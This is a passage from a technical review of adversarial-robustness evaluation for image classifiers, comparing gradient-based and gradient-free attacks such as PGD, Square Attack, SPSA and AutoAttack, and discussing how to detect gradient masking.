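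Here $\hat y$ is the true vector of probabilities, $\tilde y$ is the one the defense returns, and $f$ and $\tilde f$ are the gaps between the two most likely classes in each. With ξ = 0.5, the value used in their tests, the defense could return true probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% as 60%, 30% and 10%. The defense never changes which class comes first, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

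Javeri and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often such a defense makes random search err. For very small steps in random directions, two gradients at an angle θ disagree about whether a step helps with probability θ/180°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, they measured an average angle of about 25° to 28° along the path of Square Attack, which gives an error rate of about 15%. A correction term weakens the bound for larger steps and larger images, so it is of little use for squares that change each pixel value by up to 0.1, and the measured success rates are more informative. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.05 for the ℓ∞ norm and 1.0 for the ℓ2 norm, using at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

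| Defense | Bandits, ℓ∞ | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | Square Attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.03% | 99.38% | 87.76% |
| Random noise on the input | 41.47% | 80.52% | 24.92% |
| Random scaling of the logits | 25.11% | 47.31% | 12.76% |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 38.08% | 43.41% | 9.77% |
| Gradient Confusion | 28.12% | 30.71% | 4.15% |

When Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion under the ℓ∞ norm, it needed 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of its successes therefore came from the starting stripes and the first large squares, and the search hardly progressed after that.

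Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks meant for defended models, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a vision transformer. One averages ten answers per image, and the other reverses the search direction when progress stalls. The second raised the success rate against Adversarial Attack on Attackers from 26.74% to 40.53%. Against Gradient Confusion, neither did better than ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.83% of images. Averaging succeeded on 24.04%, probably because repeating a query returns the same answer, so nine of every ten queries are wasted. Neither attack was designed for Gradient Confusion, so these results don't show that it resists adaptive attacks in general. An attack that uses only the predicted class, for example, would get exactly the same answers with the defense as without it.

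These defenses are meant for companies that let the public query a model but keep its parameters secret, and making attacks harder is useful there. They add nothing against the white-box attacker that robustness claims usually assume, because that attacker can read the true logits before the extra layer alters them. Gradient Confusion never changes the predicted class, so every image that fools the bare classifier also fools the defended one. The true robust accuracy is therefore the same with and without the layer, and Square Attack on the bare ResNet-18 shows that it is below 1%. But with the layer in place, the same attack fails on 69% of the images.

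An evaluator with full access to the model should therefore remove such layers first and attack the underlying classifier. If the defense adds noise to the input, the predicted class can change from one query to the next, so the evaluator also has to test each resulting image several times on the complete system.

### Two attacks misled in the same way

A model can mislead both kinds of attack without adding noise or altering its scores. Adversarial Interpolation, a training method by Zhang and Xu (2020), produces an ordinary, deterministic network that returns its true scores. Gomes tested it and Feature Scatter, a related method by Zhang and Wang (2019), on CIFAR-10, and Croce and Hein evaluated networks trained with each method. The table shows results at a budget of 8/255, with PGD as the gradient attack in Gomes's tests and APGD with cross-entropy in Croce and Hein's.

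| Network and evaluation | Unaltered images | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation, Gomes | 91.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% (SPSA) | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation, Croce and Hein | 90.25% | 71.40% | 66.88% (Square Attack) | 36.45% |
| Feature Scatter, Gomes | 87.0% | 67.5% | 67.0% (SPSA) | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter, Croce and Hein | 89.98% | 64.42% | 59.12% (Square Attack) | 36.64% |

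In Gomes's test of Adversarial Interpolation, PGD and SPSA gave robust accuracies within half a point of each other, and both were at least 34 points too high. Square Attack gave 66.88%, which would also have seemed to confirm the 68.7% that Zhang and Xu had reported.

A better gradient attack revealed the model's weakness. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with the DLR loss left the model with 49.40% accuracy, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn left it with 37.54%. The loss and the target class both mattered, much as they did for UAT++, and SPSA may have followed PGD in the wrong direction here too. Square Attack does not follow a gradient, but it tries to lower the margin at every step, so it can also settle on a wrong class whose boundary is out of reach. Neither Gomes nor Croce and Hein tested this explanation.

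SPSA's agreement with PGD should have raised suspicion. Gomes ran SPSA with only 256 samples and 15 iterations, far less than Uesato and colleagues allowed. On the nine other published defenses in the same test, this weak SPSA left accuracy 2.5 to 12.5 points higher than PGD did. It matched PGD only on Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, the two models Gomes identified as masking their gradients.

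Raising the perturbation budget gave a clearer sign that the attacks were failing. When Gomes doubled it to 16/255, PGD lowered the accuracy of the nine other defenses by 26 to 34 points. Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points under PGD and not at all under SPSA. With no limit on the perturbation, its accuracy under PGD was still 4.0%, although the true accuracy is then zero.

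## What it proves when the two kinds of attack agree or disagree

Without further premises, comparing a gradient-free attack with PGD does not show whether a model masks its gradients. Evaluators usually conclude that it does if the gradient-free attack does better, and that it doesn't if the gradient-free attack does worse.

### When the gradient-free attack does better

Written out in full, the argument for masking has five steps:

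1. The gradient attack found no adversarial example for certain images.
2. The gradient-free attack found one for some of these images.
3. So the model is not robust at those images, and the robust accuracy measured with the gradient attack is too high.
4. An attacker who has the gradient can do everything that an attacker without it can, so a sound gradient attack should have found these examples too.
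5. So the model masks its gradients.

Step 3 follows from the first two without further assumptions. An adversarial example proves that the model makes an error within the allowed set, because anyone can check that the example lies in that set and that the model misclassifies it, however the attack found it.

Step 5 does not follow. Step 4 shows only that something was wrong with the gradient attack, and a misleading gradient is only one of several possible explanations.

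The gradient-based attack may have taken too few steps. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original 10-step PGD evaluation of Pang and colleagues' ensemble of deliberately different networks. Robust accuracy on 100 test images was 48%, but it fell to 0% when PGD took 100 steps. Any gradient-free attack that left less than 48% would have beaten the original evaluation, even though PGD could follow the gradients. Too few random starts can have the same effect, as on the logit-pairing networks that PGD broke only after thousands of starts.

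The gradient-based attack may also have found adversarial examples and failed to return them. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including CleverHans and Torchattacks, returned the last image on the attack's path even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, this happened on 23% of the images. Square Attack stops at its first success, so it avoids this error and could beat PGD for that reason alone.

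A poorly chosen loss function is harder to notice. The gradient of the margin has two parts, one that raises the score of the strongest wrong class and one that lowers the score of the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks in which these parts point in opposite directions and the larger one sends the attack the wrong way. Suppose an image can move only left or right, by up to 2 units, and the correct class has a score of 5 and the wrong class a score of 2. Over the first unit to the right, the correct class's score falls by 3 and the wrong class's by 1, and after that neither changes. An attack that follows the margin goes right, where the margin drops from 3 to 1, and stops there without success. To the left, the wrong class's score climbs steadily to 4. The correct class's score rises at first, so the margin grows, but by the far end that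 score has dropped to 3 and the model makes an error. An attack that follows only the wrong class's score goes left and finds this adversarial example.

Ma and colleagues built an attack on this idea. It spends its first 20 steps on one of the two parts, alternating between them from one start to the next, and its last 80 steps on the full margin. They tried it on a CIFAR-10 network that Kim and Wang had trained with sensible adversarial training, which stops perturbing a training image once the loss passes a threshold. The network's robust accuracy was 60.61% under PGD with cross-entropy, 60.68% under PGD with the margin, and 39.91% under the new attack. For a network trained with Wang and Zhang's method, it was 61.20% under PGD and 39.39% under the new attack.

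One likely cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. When Ma and colleagues added it to ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under their own attack it fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the gain under PGD did not reflect real robustness.

Whether this counts as masking depends partly on the definition. Ma and colleagues call it masking because the gradient of the usual loss points the attack in the wrong direction. But the network's gradients are exact, and an attack with a better objective can follow them to the adversarial examples. The distinction affects what the evaluator does next. If the loss is at fault, a better gradient attack will probably find many more examples than the gradient-free attack did. If no gradient leads to adversarial examples, the evaluator has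 to rely on querying the model.

### Comparing averages and single images

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, and called the reverse "strong evidence for gradient masking". Later in the same guidelines, they write more cautiously that such a result often indicates masking and that someone could improve the gradient attack. The later wording is better because it also covers gradient attacks that use too few steps or a poor loss.

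A gradient-based attack should do at least as well as a gradient-free one on each image as well as on average, because averages can hide a failure. Suppose PGD breaks 53 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 49. If all 49 are among the 53, the gradient-free attack adds nothing. If 10 of them are not, the two attacks together break 63 images, and robust accuracy is at most 37% instead of 47%. The averages are the same in both cases, and the gradient-free attack looks weaker in each.

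Even with sound gradients, only the gradient-free attack will break a few of the images, because neither attack is perfect. On the adversarially trained network that Uesato and colleagues tested, SPSA broke 0.2% of the images that way. When there are more, Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether those images are related and why the gradient attack missed them. If the gradient is zero at every one of them, for example, the cause is probably masking. If more steps or another loss breaks most of them, the gradient attack was too weak. If no gradient attack works, masking is the most likely explanation, but an untried gradient attack might still break them.

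### When the gradient-free attack does worse

The argument for sound gradients looks similar, but it contains a much weaker premise:

1. The gradient-free attack broke fewer images than the gradient attack, and few or none that the gradient attack had missed.
2. If the model had many adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient-free attack would have found a good share of them.
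3. So the gradient attack missed few adversarial examples, and the model does not mask its gradients.

Evaluators report step 1 but usually don't state step 2. Uesato and colleagues phrase step 2 as a question to ask of any evaluation: if the model had adversarial inputs, "would the adversarial evaluation detect these inputs?" They argue that evaluators can often reason about this in advance from how the model and the attack work, whereas nobody can determine a model's true robustness from its design.

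Step 2 is false for a defense that chooses at random among several networks, because the randomness hampers Square Attack more than PGD. It is also false for Adversarial Interpolation, on which PGD and SPSA agreed but were both far off. It is false again whenever the gradient-free attack is too weak to find much on any model, because such an attack does worse than PGD whether or not the gradients are sound, and so its result is no evidence about them.

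When a gradient-free attack fails to beat PGD, the strength of that evidence against gradient masking depends on how often the attack would beat PGD on a masked model. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's gradients are masked, making PGD less effective, and that the gradient-free attack never beats PGD on an unmasked model. If the attack would beat PGD on 80% of masked models, its failure to do so lowers the chance of masking from 30% to about 8%. If it would beat PGD on only 10% of masked models, the chance falls to about 28%, which is hardly worth the computation.

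### A count on 28 networks

Croce and Hein's figures allow a rough test of both arguments. They list the result of each attack in AutoAttack for 28 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attack, 25 of them at 8/255 and three at 0.031. The counts below come from comparing columns in the paper and do not appear in it. The gradient attack is APGD with cross-entropy, the check is one run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries, and the best available estimate of true robust accuracy is the result of the whole ensemble.

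APGD with cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 points on nine networks:

| Defense | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | Square Attack | Targeted APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% | 26.93% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 41.16% | 40.22% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.25% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
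| Wang and Zhang | 92.80% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Feature Scatter | 89.98% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 20.44% | 32.34% | 18.50% |
| Pang, 2020 | 80.89% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.50% | 43.48% |

Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on seven of these nine networks and on none of the other 19, so in this sample a win was a reliable sign that robustness had been seriously overstated. It was a poor sign that gradients were useless, because targeted APGD-DLR, which also follows gradients, left a lower robust accuracy than Square Attack on six of the seven. The exception was k-winners-take-all.

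When Square Attack beat the gradient-based attack, its result also gave little indication of how much that attack had overstated robustness. On four of the seven networks, Square Attack's robust accuracy figure was still more than 20 points too high. An evaluator who stopped at Square Attack's figure for Adversarial Interpolation would have corrected 4.5 of the 35 points of error.

Square Attack missed the network by Kim and Wang and one of the two by Wang and Zhang. So of the 21 networks that passed the check, two had badly overstated robustness, by 22 and 30 points. The share of networks with badly overstated robustness was 32% before the check and 10% among those that passed.

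Comparing totals would not have singled out the two networks. Their accuracy was 4.7 and 5.1 points higher under Square Attack than under APGD with cross-entropy, and the difference was between 4.2 and 8.9 points on 17 of the 19 other networks. A rule that flagged every network with a difference under 5.2 points would have caught both, but it would also have flagged five networks on which the gradient attack was nearly right. Comparing results on individual images might have worked better, but Croce and Hein published only totals.

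Square Attack beat the strongest gradient attack, targeted APGD-DLR, on only one of the 28 networks, k-winners-take-all. That was also the only network on which targeted APGD-DLR overestimated robust accuracy by more than 10 points. RobustBench now flags an entry when Square Attack does better than all the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, a rule that would have flagged one of these 28 networks.

The sample is too small for precise rates. Seven detections out of nine are compatible with a true detection rate between 40% and 97%, and zero false alarms among 19 networks are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. The nine cases are also not independent, because four of them come from three training methods that, according to Ma and colleagues, all smooth the labels. Lowering the cut-off from 10 points to 5 raises the number of overstated networks to 11, of which Square Attack still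 catches only seven.

The networks all come from defenses published between 2018 and 2020 whose developers released their models or code or sent them on request. Newer defenses may hamper the attacks in other ways.

The reference value is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It also includes Square Attack's own successes, which makes the check look better on k-winners-take-all. Measured against targeted APGD-DLR alone, the cross-entropy attack's estimate for that network was only 7.7 points too high, and the network would not have made the list. If all four attacks miss the same adversarial examples, a network whose robustness is badly overstated counts as sound. There is some evidence that this is rare for adversarial training. Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks, including Square Attack, with their own versions and tested 17 defenses, many of them from the same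 list. The new ensemble lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.40 points.

The pattern does not hold on MNIST, where Square Attack beat APGD with cross-entropy on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. One of these networks has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. APGD with cross-entropy left it with 95.32% accuracy and Square Attack with 93.97%, so the gradient attack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 2 points. The rule of Carlini and colleagues flags all nine networks, whether the gradient attack is off by 2 points or 30.

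### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can check an attack by putting an adversarial example into the model and seeing whether the attack finds it. Carlini and colleagues had already advised trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a standard procedure that breaks the defended model itself and is repeated for each test image.

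1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, which computes the logits.
2. Draw 999 random points from inside the allowed set and one point from a corner, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε.
3. Train a new last layer that sorts images into two classes, with the original image and the 999 inner points in one class and the corner point in the other.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the image if it doesn't. If it does, the corner point is an adversarial example for the original image.
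5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this two-class model, and record whether it finds any point that the model puts in the second class.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. An adversarial example exists for every image, so a good attack should score close to 1, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Most of the network is unchanged, so whatever weakens the attack on the original model probably weakens it here too. They also rescale the new logits to the range of the old ones, because very large logits can make an attack fail.

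To keep the test from being too easy, Zimmermann and colleagues move the boundary between the classes almost all the way to the planted point, which shrinks the region the attack has to hit. They also record how often random sampling hits that region. If random points do about as well as the attack, the score is not evidence that the attack works. On the defense by Mustafa and colleagues, Zimmermann's team tested three attacks at several boundary positions. As the boundary moved closer to the planted point, the scores of PGD and its self-tuning version fell. FAB, which had reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 0.71%, scored 1.0 throughout.

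They used 512 CIFAR-10 images to test the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, all of which stronger attacks break. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of two defenses that nobody had previously broken. The attack that Sarkar and colleagues had used on their own defense scored 0.04 because of a programming error. The batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, kept updating their statistics, so the model changed while the attack ran. Freezing these layers and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defense was a detector of adversarial images by Yang and colleagues. The original attack had ignored the detector, and a new one that took it into account lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

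The procedure works with any kind of attack, so it can directly test the unstated premise that a gradient-free attack is strong enough to find adversarial examples. If Square Attack or SPSA fails to find the planted examples in a model, its failure to beat PGD on that model is no evidence that the gradients are sound. Failing the test doesn't necessarily mean the attack is too weak to break the model, because a single planted point may be harder to find than the adversarial examples a weak model has by nature. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a strong attack can fail a test that is too hard. Improved attacks on four of the 13 defenses fell below the passing score even though they had broken those defenses.

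An evaluation needs to pass this test, but passing does not prove it sound. Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack aimed away from the class the model had predicted instead of the correct class, so it corrected the model's mistake on some images. The test could not reveal this error because the planted model classifies every original image correctly. The other was the evaluation of Feature Scatter, where random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy to mean much. The test also cannot catch an attack that targets a wrong class whose boundary is out of reach, because a model with two classes has only one wrong class.

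### Indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues look for signs of failure in the gradient attack itself. They define six indicators, each tied to a cause and a remedy.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component's derivative on the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average between the image and 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient over many random points |
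| Silent success | The final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The best loss was still improving by at least 1% of its total range over the last 10 steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Attack all components of the defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

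An evaluator checks the first two indicators on a handful of images before running the attack, the next three on its results, and the last if the attack still fails. When Pintor and colleagues tried this on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, no indicator triggered. At least one triggered on each of seven defenses with flawed evaluations. The k-winners-take-all network had unstable predictions on all 10 images they checked, and the remedies lowered its measured robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still triggered after that, which suggests that its true robust accuracy was below 9%.

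These indicators and gradient-free attacks give complementary evidence. A gradient-free attack that succeeds produces adversarial examples but does not explain why PGD missed them. An indicator identifies a probable cause and takes far less computation, but it produces no adversarial example, so it can show that a result is doubtful but not that it is wrong. In a further test of six supposedly robust models, five of them from well-known defenses on RobustBench, the self-tuning version of PGD failed on some images for every model even with no limit on the perturbation. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Yet for two of these defenses, by Carmon and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the ensemble built by Ma and colleagues lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.03 and 0.05 points. An attack that gets stuck far from an image may still work well within 8/255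 of it.

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

### Exact answers for small networks

For very small networks, a program can either prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image or find one. A network built from ReLU units is linear within each of many regions, so the program can write it as a set of linear equations with a condition for every unit. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used one such program, Reluplex, to measure how close a gradient attack comes to finding the smallest successful perturbation. They determined the size of that perturbation to within 0.001 by running Reluplex at different distances.

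"Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" used the verifier Reluplex to check Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units each. For each of 10 images, Reluplex searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would produce each of the nine wrong classes, 90 searches in all. On the ordinary network, 38 searches finished in the time allowed. The attack's perturbations averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained copy, 81 searches finished, and the averages were 0.211 and 0.193. The attack's perturbations were about 12% larger than the minimum on average, which supports the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks come close to the worst case.

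In many individual cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because the attack started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small first step towards the true solution made it succeed, while random first steps hardly helped. For the adversarially trained network, an image with average values would count as robust at a budget of 0.2, although an adversarial example exists at 0.193.

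The same study also proves that a defense improved robustness, which no attack can do. In the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the smallest successful perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This gain holds against every possible attack, with or without gradients, but only for those images and that network.

An exact method could also measure how often the unspoken premise holds. An evaluator would train a small network with the defense in question, prove which images have adversarial examples, and count how often a gradient-free attack succeeds on those images when PGD fails. The main obstacle is speed, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method solves it quickly in every case. In 2017, proofs were feasible only for networks with a few hundred units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017)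 found exact minimum distances on MNIST 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex under the ℓ∞ norm. It also found that the lower bounds from quicker, approximate proofs were well below the true minimum on every network, and further below on deeper ones, so they are a poor substitute for an exact answer.

Failures on a small network transfer to larger ones better than successes do. Carlini, Katz and colleagues expect a defense that fails on a large dataset to fail on a small one too, so a proof of failure on the small one is a useful warning. A proof of success on a network with 72 hidden units does not guarantee that the defense will work on one with millions of weights.

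## How the check is run in practice

Before 2020, researchers who wanted a gradient-free check had to choose an attack and its settings themselves, and they could easily miss that their choice was weak. AutoAttack, introduced that year, uses a preset group of attacks and settings that includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Researchers who report a standard AutoAttack result have therefore run a gradient-free attack, often without intending to check for gradient masking.

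### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein wanted an evaluation that needs no tuning, because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had overstated robustness. The evaluator supplies a model, test images, a norm and a budget ε. The code then runs four attacks:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps from one start.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image.
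3. FAB-T, for 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack with the margin loss, in one run of 5,000 queries.

Nine classes are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

APGD adjusts its step size automatically, starting at 2ε and checking its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image so far. This lets it explore the allowed set with large steps early on and refine the best result with smaller steps later.

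An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein combine such different methods because each attack can fail badly on some model, and because two attacks that break a similar number of images may break different ones. In their main comparison, robust accuracy under cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points higher than under the best single attack for the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and under 12 for targeted APGD-DLR. Robust accuracy under the full ensemble was lower than the published figure on 48 of 49 deterministic models, and more than 10 points lower on 13 of them. Under Square Attack alone, it was lower than published on 17 models, including all nine MNIST networks.

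The public code runs the attacks in the order listed and passes each one only the images that no earlier attack has broken. Square Attack therefore runs only on images that three gradient attacks failed to break. The drop in robust accuracy during its run is the share of images that only Square Attack broke, and an evaluator can read it from the log.

For randomized models, the public code offers a separate version with only the two APGD attacks, which average each gradient over 20 passes through the model. It leaves out Square Attack and so has no gradient-free check, although Croce and Hein tried an averaged form of Square Attack in their paper. It also leaves out FAB-T, whose adversarial images lie so close to the class boundary that a little noise can push them back across it.

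### Warnings and exclusions

In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks for models on which the standard version may be unreliable. The code prints a warning in five cases:

- The model gives different outputs when the code classifies the same images several times. The developers then recommend the version for randomized models.
- The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they are probably probabilities. The attacks need logits.
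- The gradient of the DLR loss is exactly zero for some images at the start of an attack.
- The model calls gradient functions while it classifies an image, which suggests that it runs an optimization loop at test time.
- Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks had left. The developers then recommend more queries and restarts, or an adaptive attack.

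The last warning is a check on AutoAttack's own gradient attacks, which are much stronger than the PGD runs in many papers. It rarely appears for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. On 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that did best at 8/255, the full ensemble came within 0.2 points of targeted APGD-DLR alone, so the warning could not have appeared. A new defense that triggers it is behaving unusually.

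RobustBench excludes from its ranking models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models with randomness at test time, and models that run an optimization loop to classify an image. Its maintainers argue that these features make standard attacks less effective or far more computationally demanding, and have not produced competitive robustness. When gradients are zero, an evaluator must use either gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or a workaround specific to the defense, which nobody can standardize. Randomness makes even the definition of robust accuracy less clear. The exclusions keep the comparison fair, but they also remove many of the models for which a gradient-free check would be most useful.

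Those models need adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defenses, most of whose developers had already tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A year later, Yao and colleagues automated part of the work with their search. It found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 models, and it chose NES for k-winners-take-all. The two results are compatible because a search can only combine the components its programmers supply, and Tramèr and colleagues had to invent new losses for some defenses. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

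### A gain that shrinks under AutoAttack

Recent papers use the check in very different ways. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the Square Attack run included in AutoAttack. The paper's defense, A3, is a small module that scales down the activations in a late layer, by a different factor for each channel. During training, the module is also run in reverse to scale the activations up. A ranking loss penalizes the network if its error on an adversarial image is larger with the activations scaled down than with them scaled up.

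The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The margin attack is a 30-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Training | PGD, 100 steps | Margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With A3, without the ranking loss | 49.03% | 49.61% | 45.41% |
| With A3 | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Gonçalves and colleagues argue that A3 does not obfuscate gradients, because PGD gets stronger with more steps and with a larger budget, and because Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. These observations are correct, but they don't rule out that PGD seriously overestimates A3's robustness. Square Attack was also weaker than cross-entropy APGD on Kim and Wang's network, and APGD overstated that network's robust accuracy by 22 points.

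A3 raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The ranking loss alone added 8.0 points under PGD and 1.9 under AutoAttack. The margin attack was slightly weaker than PGD on the ordinary network, but on the network with A3 it lowered accuracy 4.7 points further than PGD did, in fewer steps. This resembles the effect of label smoothing, which makes cross-entropy a poor guide for the attack while the gradients stay usable. The 3.0-point gain under AutoAttack is the better estimate of what A3 adds.

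The formula for A3's scaling mask also contains random noise. If this noise stays on at test time, the network is randomized, and the standard version of AutoAttack is unsuitable for testing it. Classifying the same images twice would show whether the noise is on.

### Sixteen directions for 784 pixels

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, ran a separate gradient-free attack but gave it very little computation. A kernel machine scores an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The paper compares several such models with neural networks, mostly on 28 × 28 greyscale images. The gradient attacks were APGD and 100-step PGD, both with cross-entropy loss. The gradient-free attack, SPSA, used 16 random directions per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression.

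The gradient estimate was noisy. With 784 pixels and 16 directions, its cosine with the true gradient is about 0.14 if the loss is roughly linear. With 32 directions the cosine is 0.20, and with the 8,192 that Uesato and colleagues used it would be 0.96. The estimate was also very local, because Yadav and colleagues set the width to half of ε but capped it at 0.001, a tenth of the width that Uesato and colleagues used. The width therefore stayed at the cap for every budget above about 0.5/255.

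The table gives some of their results on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The support vector machine (SVM) is a kernel machine, and "Laplacian" and "Gaussian" are two ways of measuring similarity. The random-feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with 50,000 random functions of the image.

| Model | Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian random-feature classifier | 2/255 | 86.66% | 69.48% |
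| Laplacian random-feature classifier | 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| Laplacian random-feature classifier | 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| Laplacian SVM | 8/255 | 82.89% | 88.32% |
| Laplacian SVM | 40/255 | 11.37% | 69.24% |
| Gaussian SVM | 40/255 | 3.89% | 58.86% |

On the Laplacian random-feature classifier, even this weak SPSA exposed an overestimate of more than 70 points. Yadav and colleagues trace the masking to a few extremely high random frequencies in the model. Suppose one feature is $\cos(100{,}000\,x)$. Its value never changes by more than 2, but its derivative can reach 100,000 and outweigh the useful features in the gradient. For this feature, a central difference with δ = 0.001 cannot exceed 1/δ, or 1,000. SPSA therefore limits the influence of the highest frequencies, which can dominate the gradients PGD uses.

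Yadav and colleagues take SPSA's weaker results on the other models as confirmation that there is no gradient masking, but SPSA can also be weaker than PGD when gradients are masked. At 40/255, SPSA left the Laplacian SVM with 69% accuracy, although PGD showed that it was at most 11%. If masked gradients had stopped PGD at 60%, SPSA would still have looked weaker, and the check would have missed an error of almost 50 points. SPSA's failure to beat PGD is evidence only against masking as extreme as in the random-feature classifier.

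The check's lack of power affects the paper's most striking comparison. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255 without adversarial training, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. The SPSA check on this type of model used 32 directions, and its results table covers the other two greyscale datasets but not KMNIST. Both gradient attacks also used only cross-entropy. The result may well be right, but it would be easy to test with a margin loss, targeted attacks and a proper run of Square Attack, a natural choice because it did so well on MNIST networks.

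*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) had the opposite weakness. It ran SPSA with 2,048 directions, which give a cosine of about 0.63 with the true gradient on CIFAR-10, but attacked only 100 images per dataset. Even if SPSA had broken no image that PGD missed, the true share of such images could have been as high as 3%. The paper concludes from the model's good accuracy under SPSA that its gradients are not obfuscated, but a model can do well under a gradient-free attack and still have almost no robustness, as JARN showed.

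### Beyond image classifiers

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) train a system to detect abnormal events in surveillance video. They attack it with 1,000-step PGD, AutoAttack and another automated ensemble, and with two gradient-free attacks, NES and Bandits. Video makes a gradient-free check difficult. A clip of 16 colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels has 2.4 million values, so even an estimate from 8,192 directions would have a cosine of only 0.06 with the true gradient. NES will therefore almost certainly do worse than PGD, whether or not the gradients are sound.

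The choice of what to attack matters more. Many detectors learn from labels for whole videos and use the highest frame score as the video's score. Nafez and colleagues show that the gradient of this maximum reaches only one frame, so an attack on the video's score leaves all the others unchanged. Their attack raises the score of every normal frame and lowers the score of every abnormal one, and they found it more effective.

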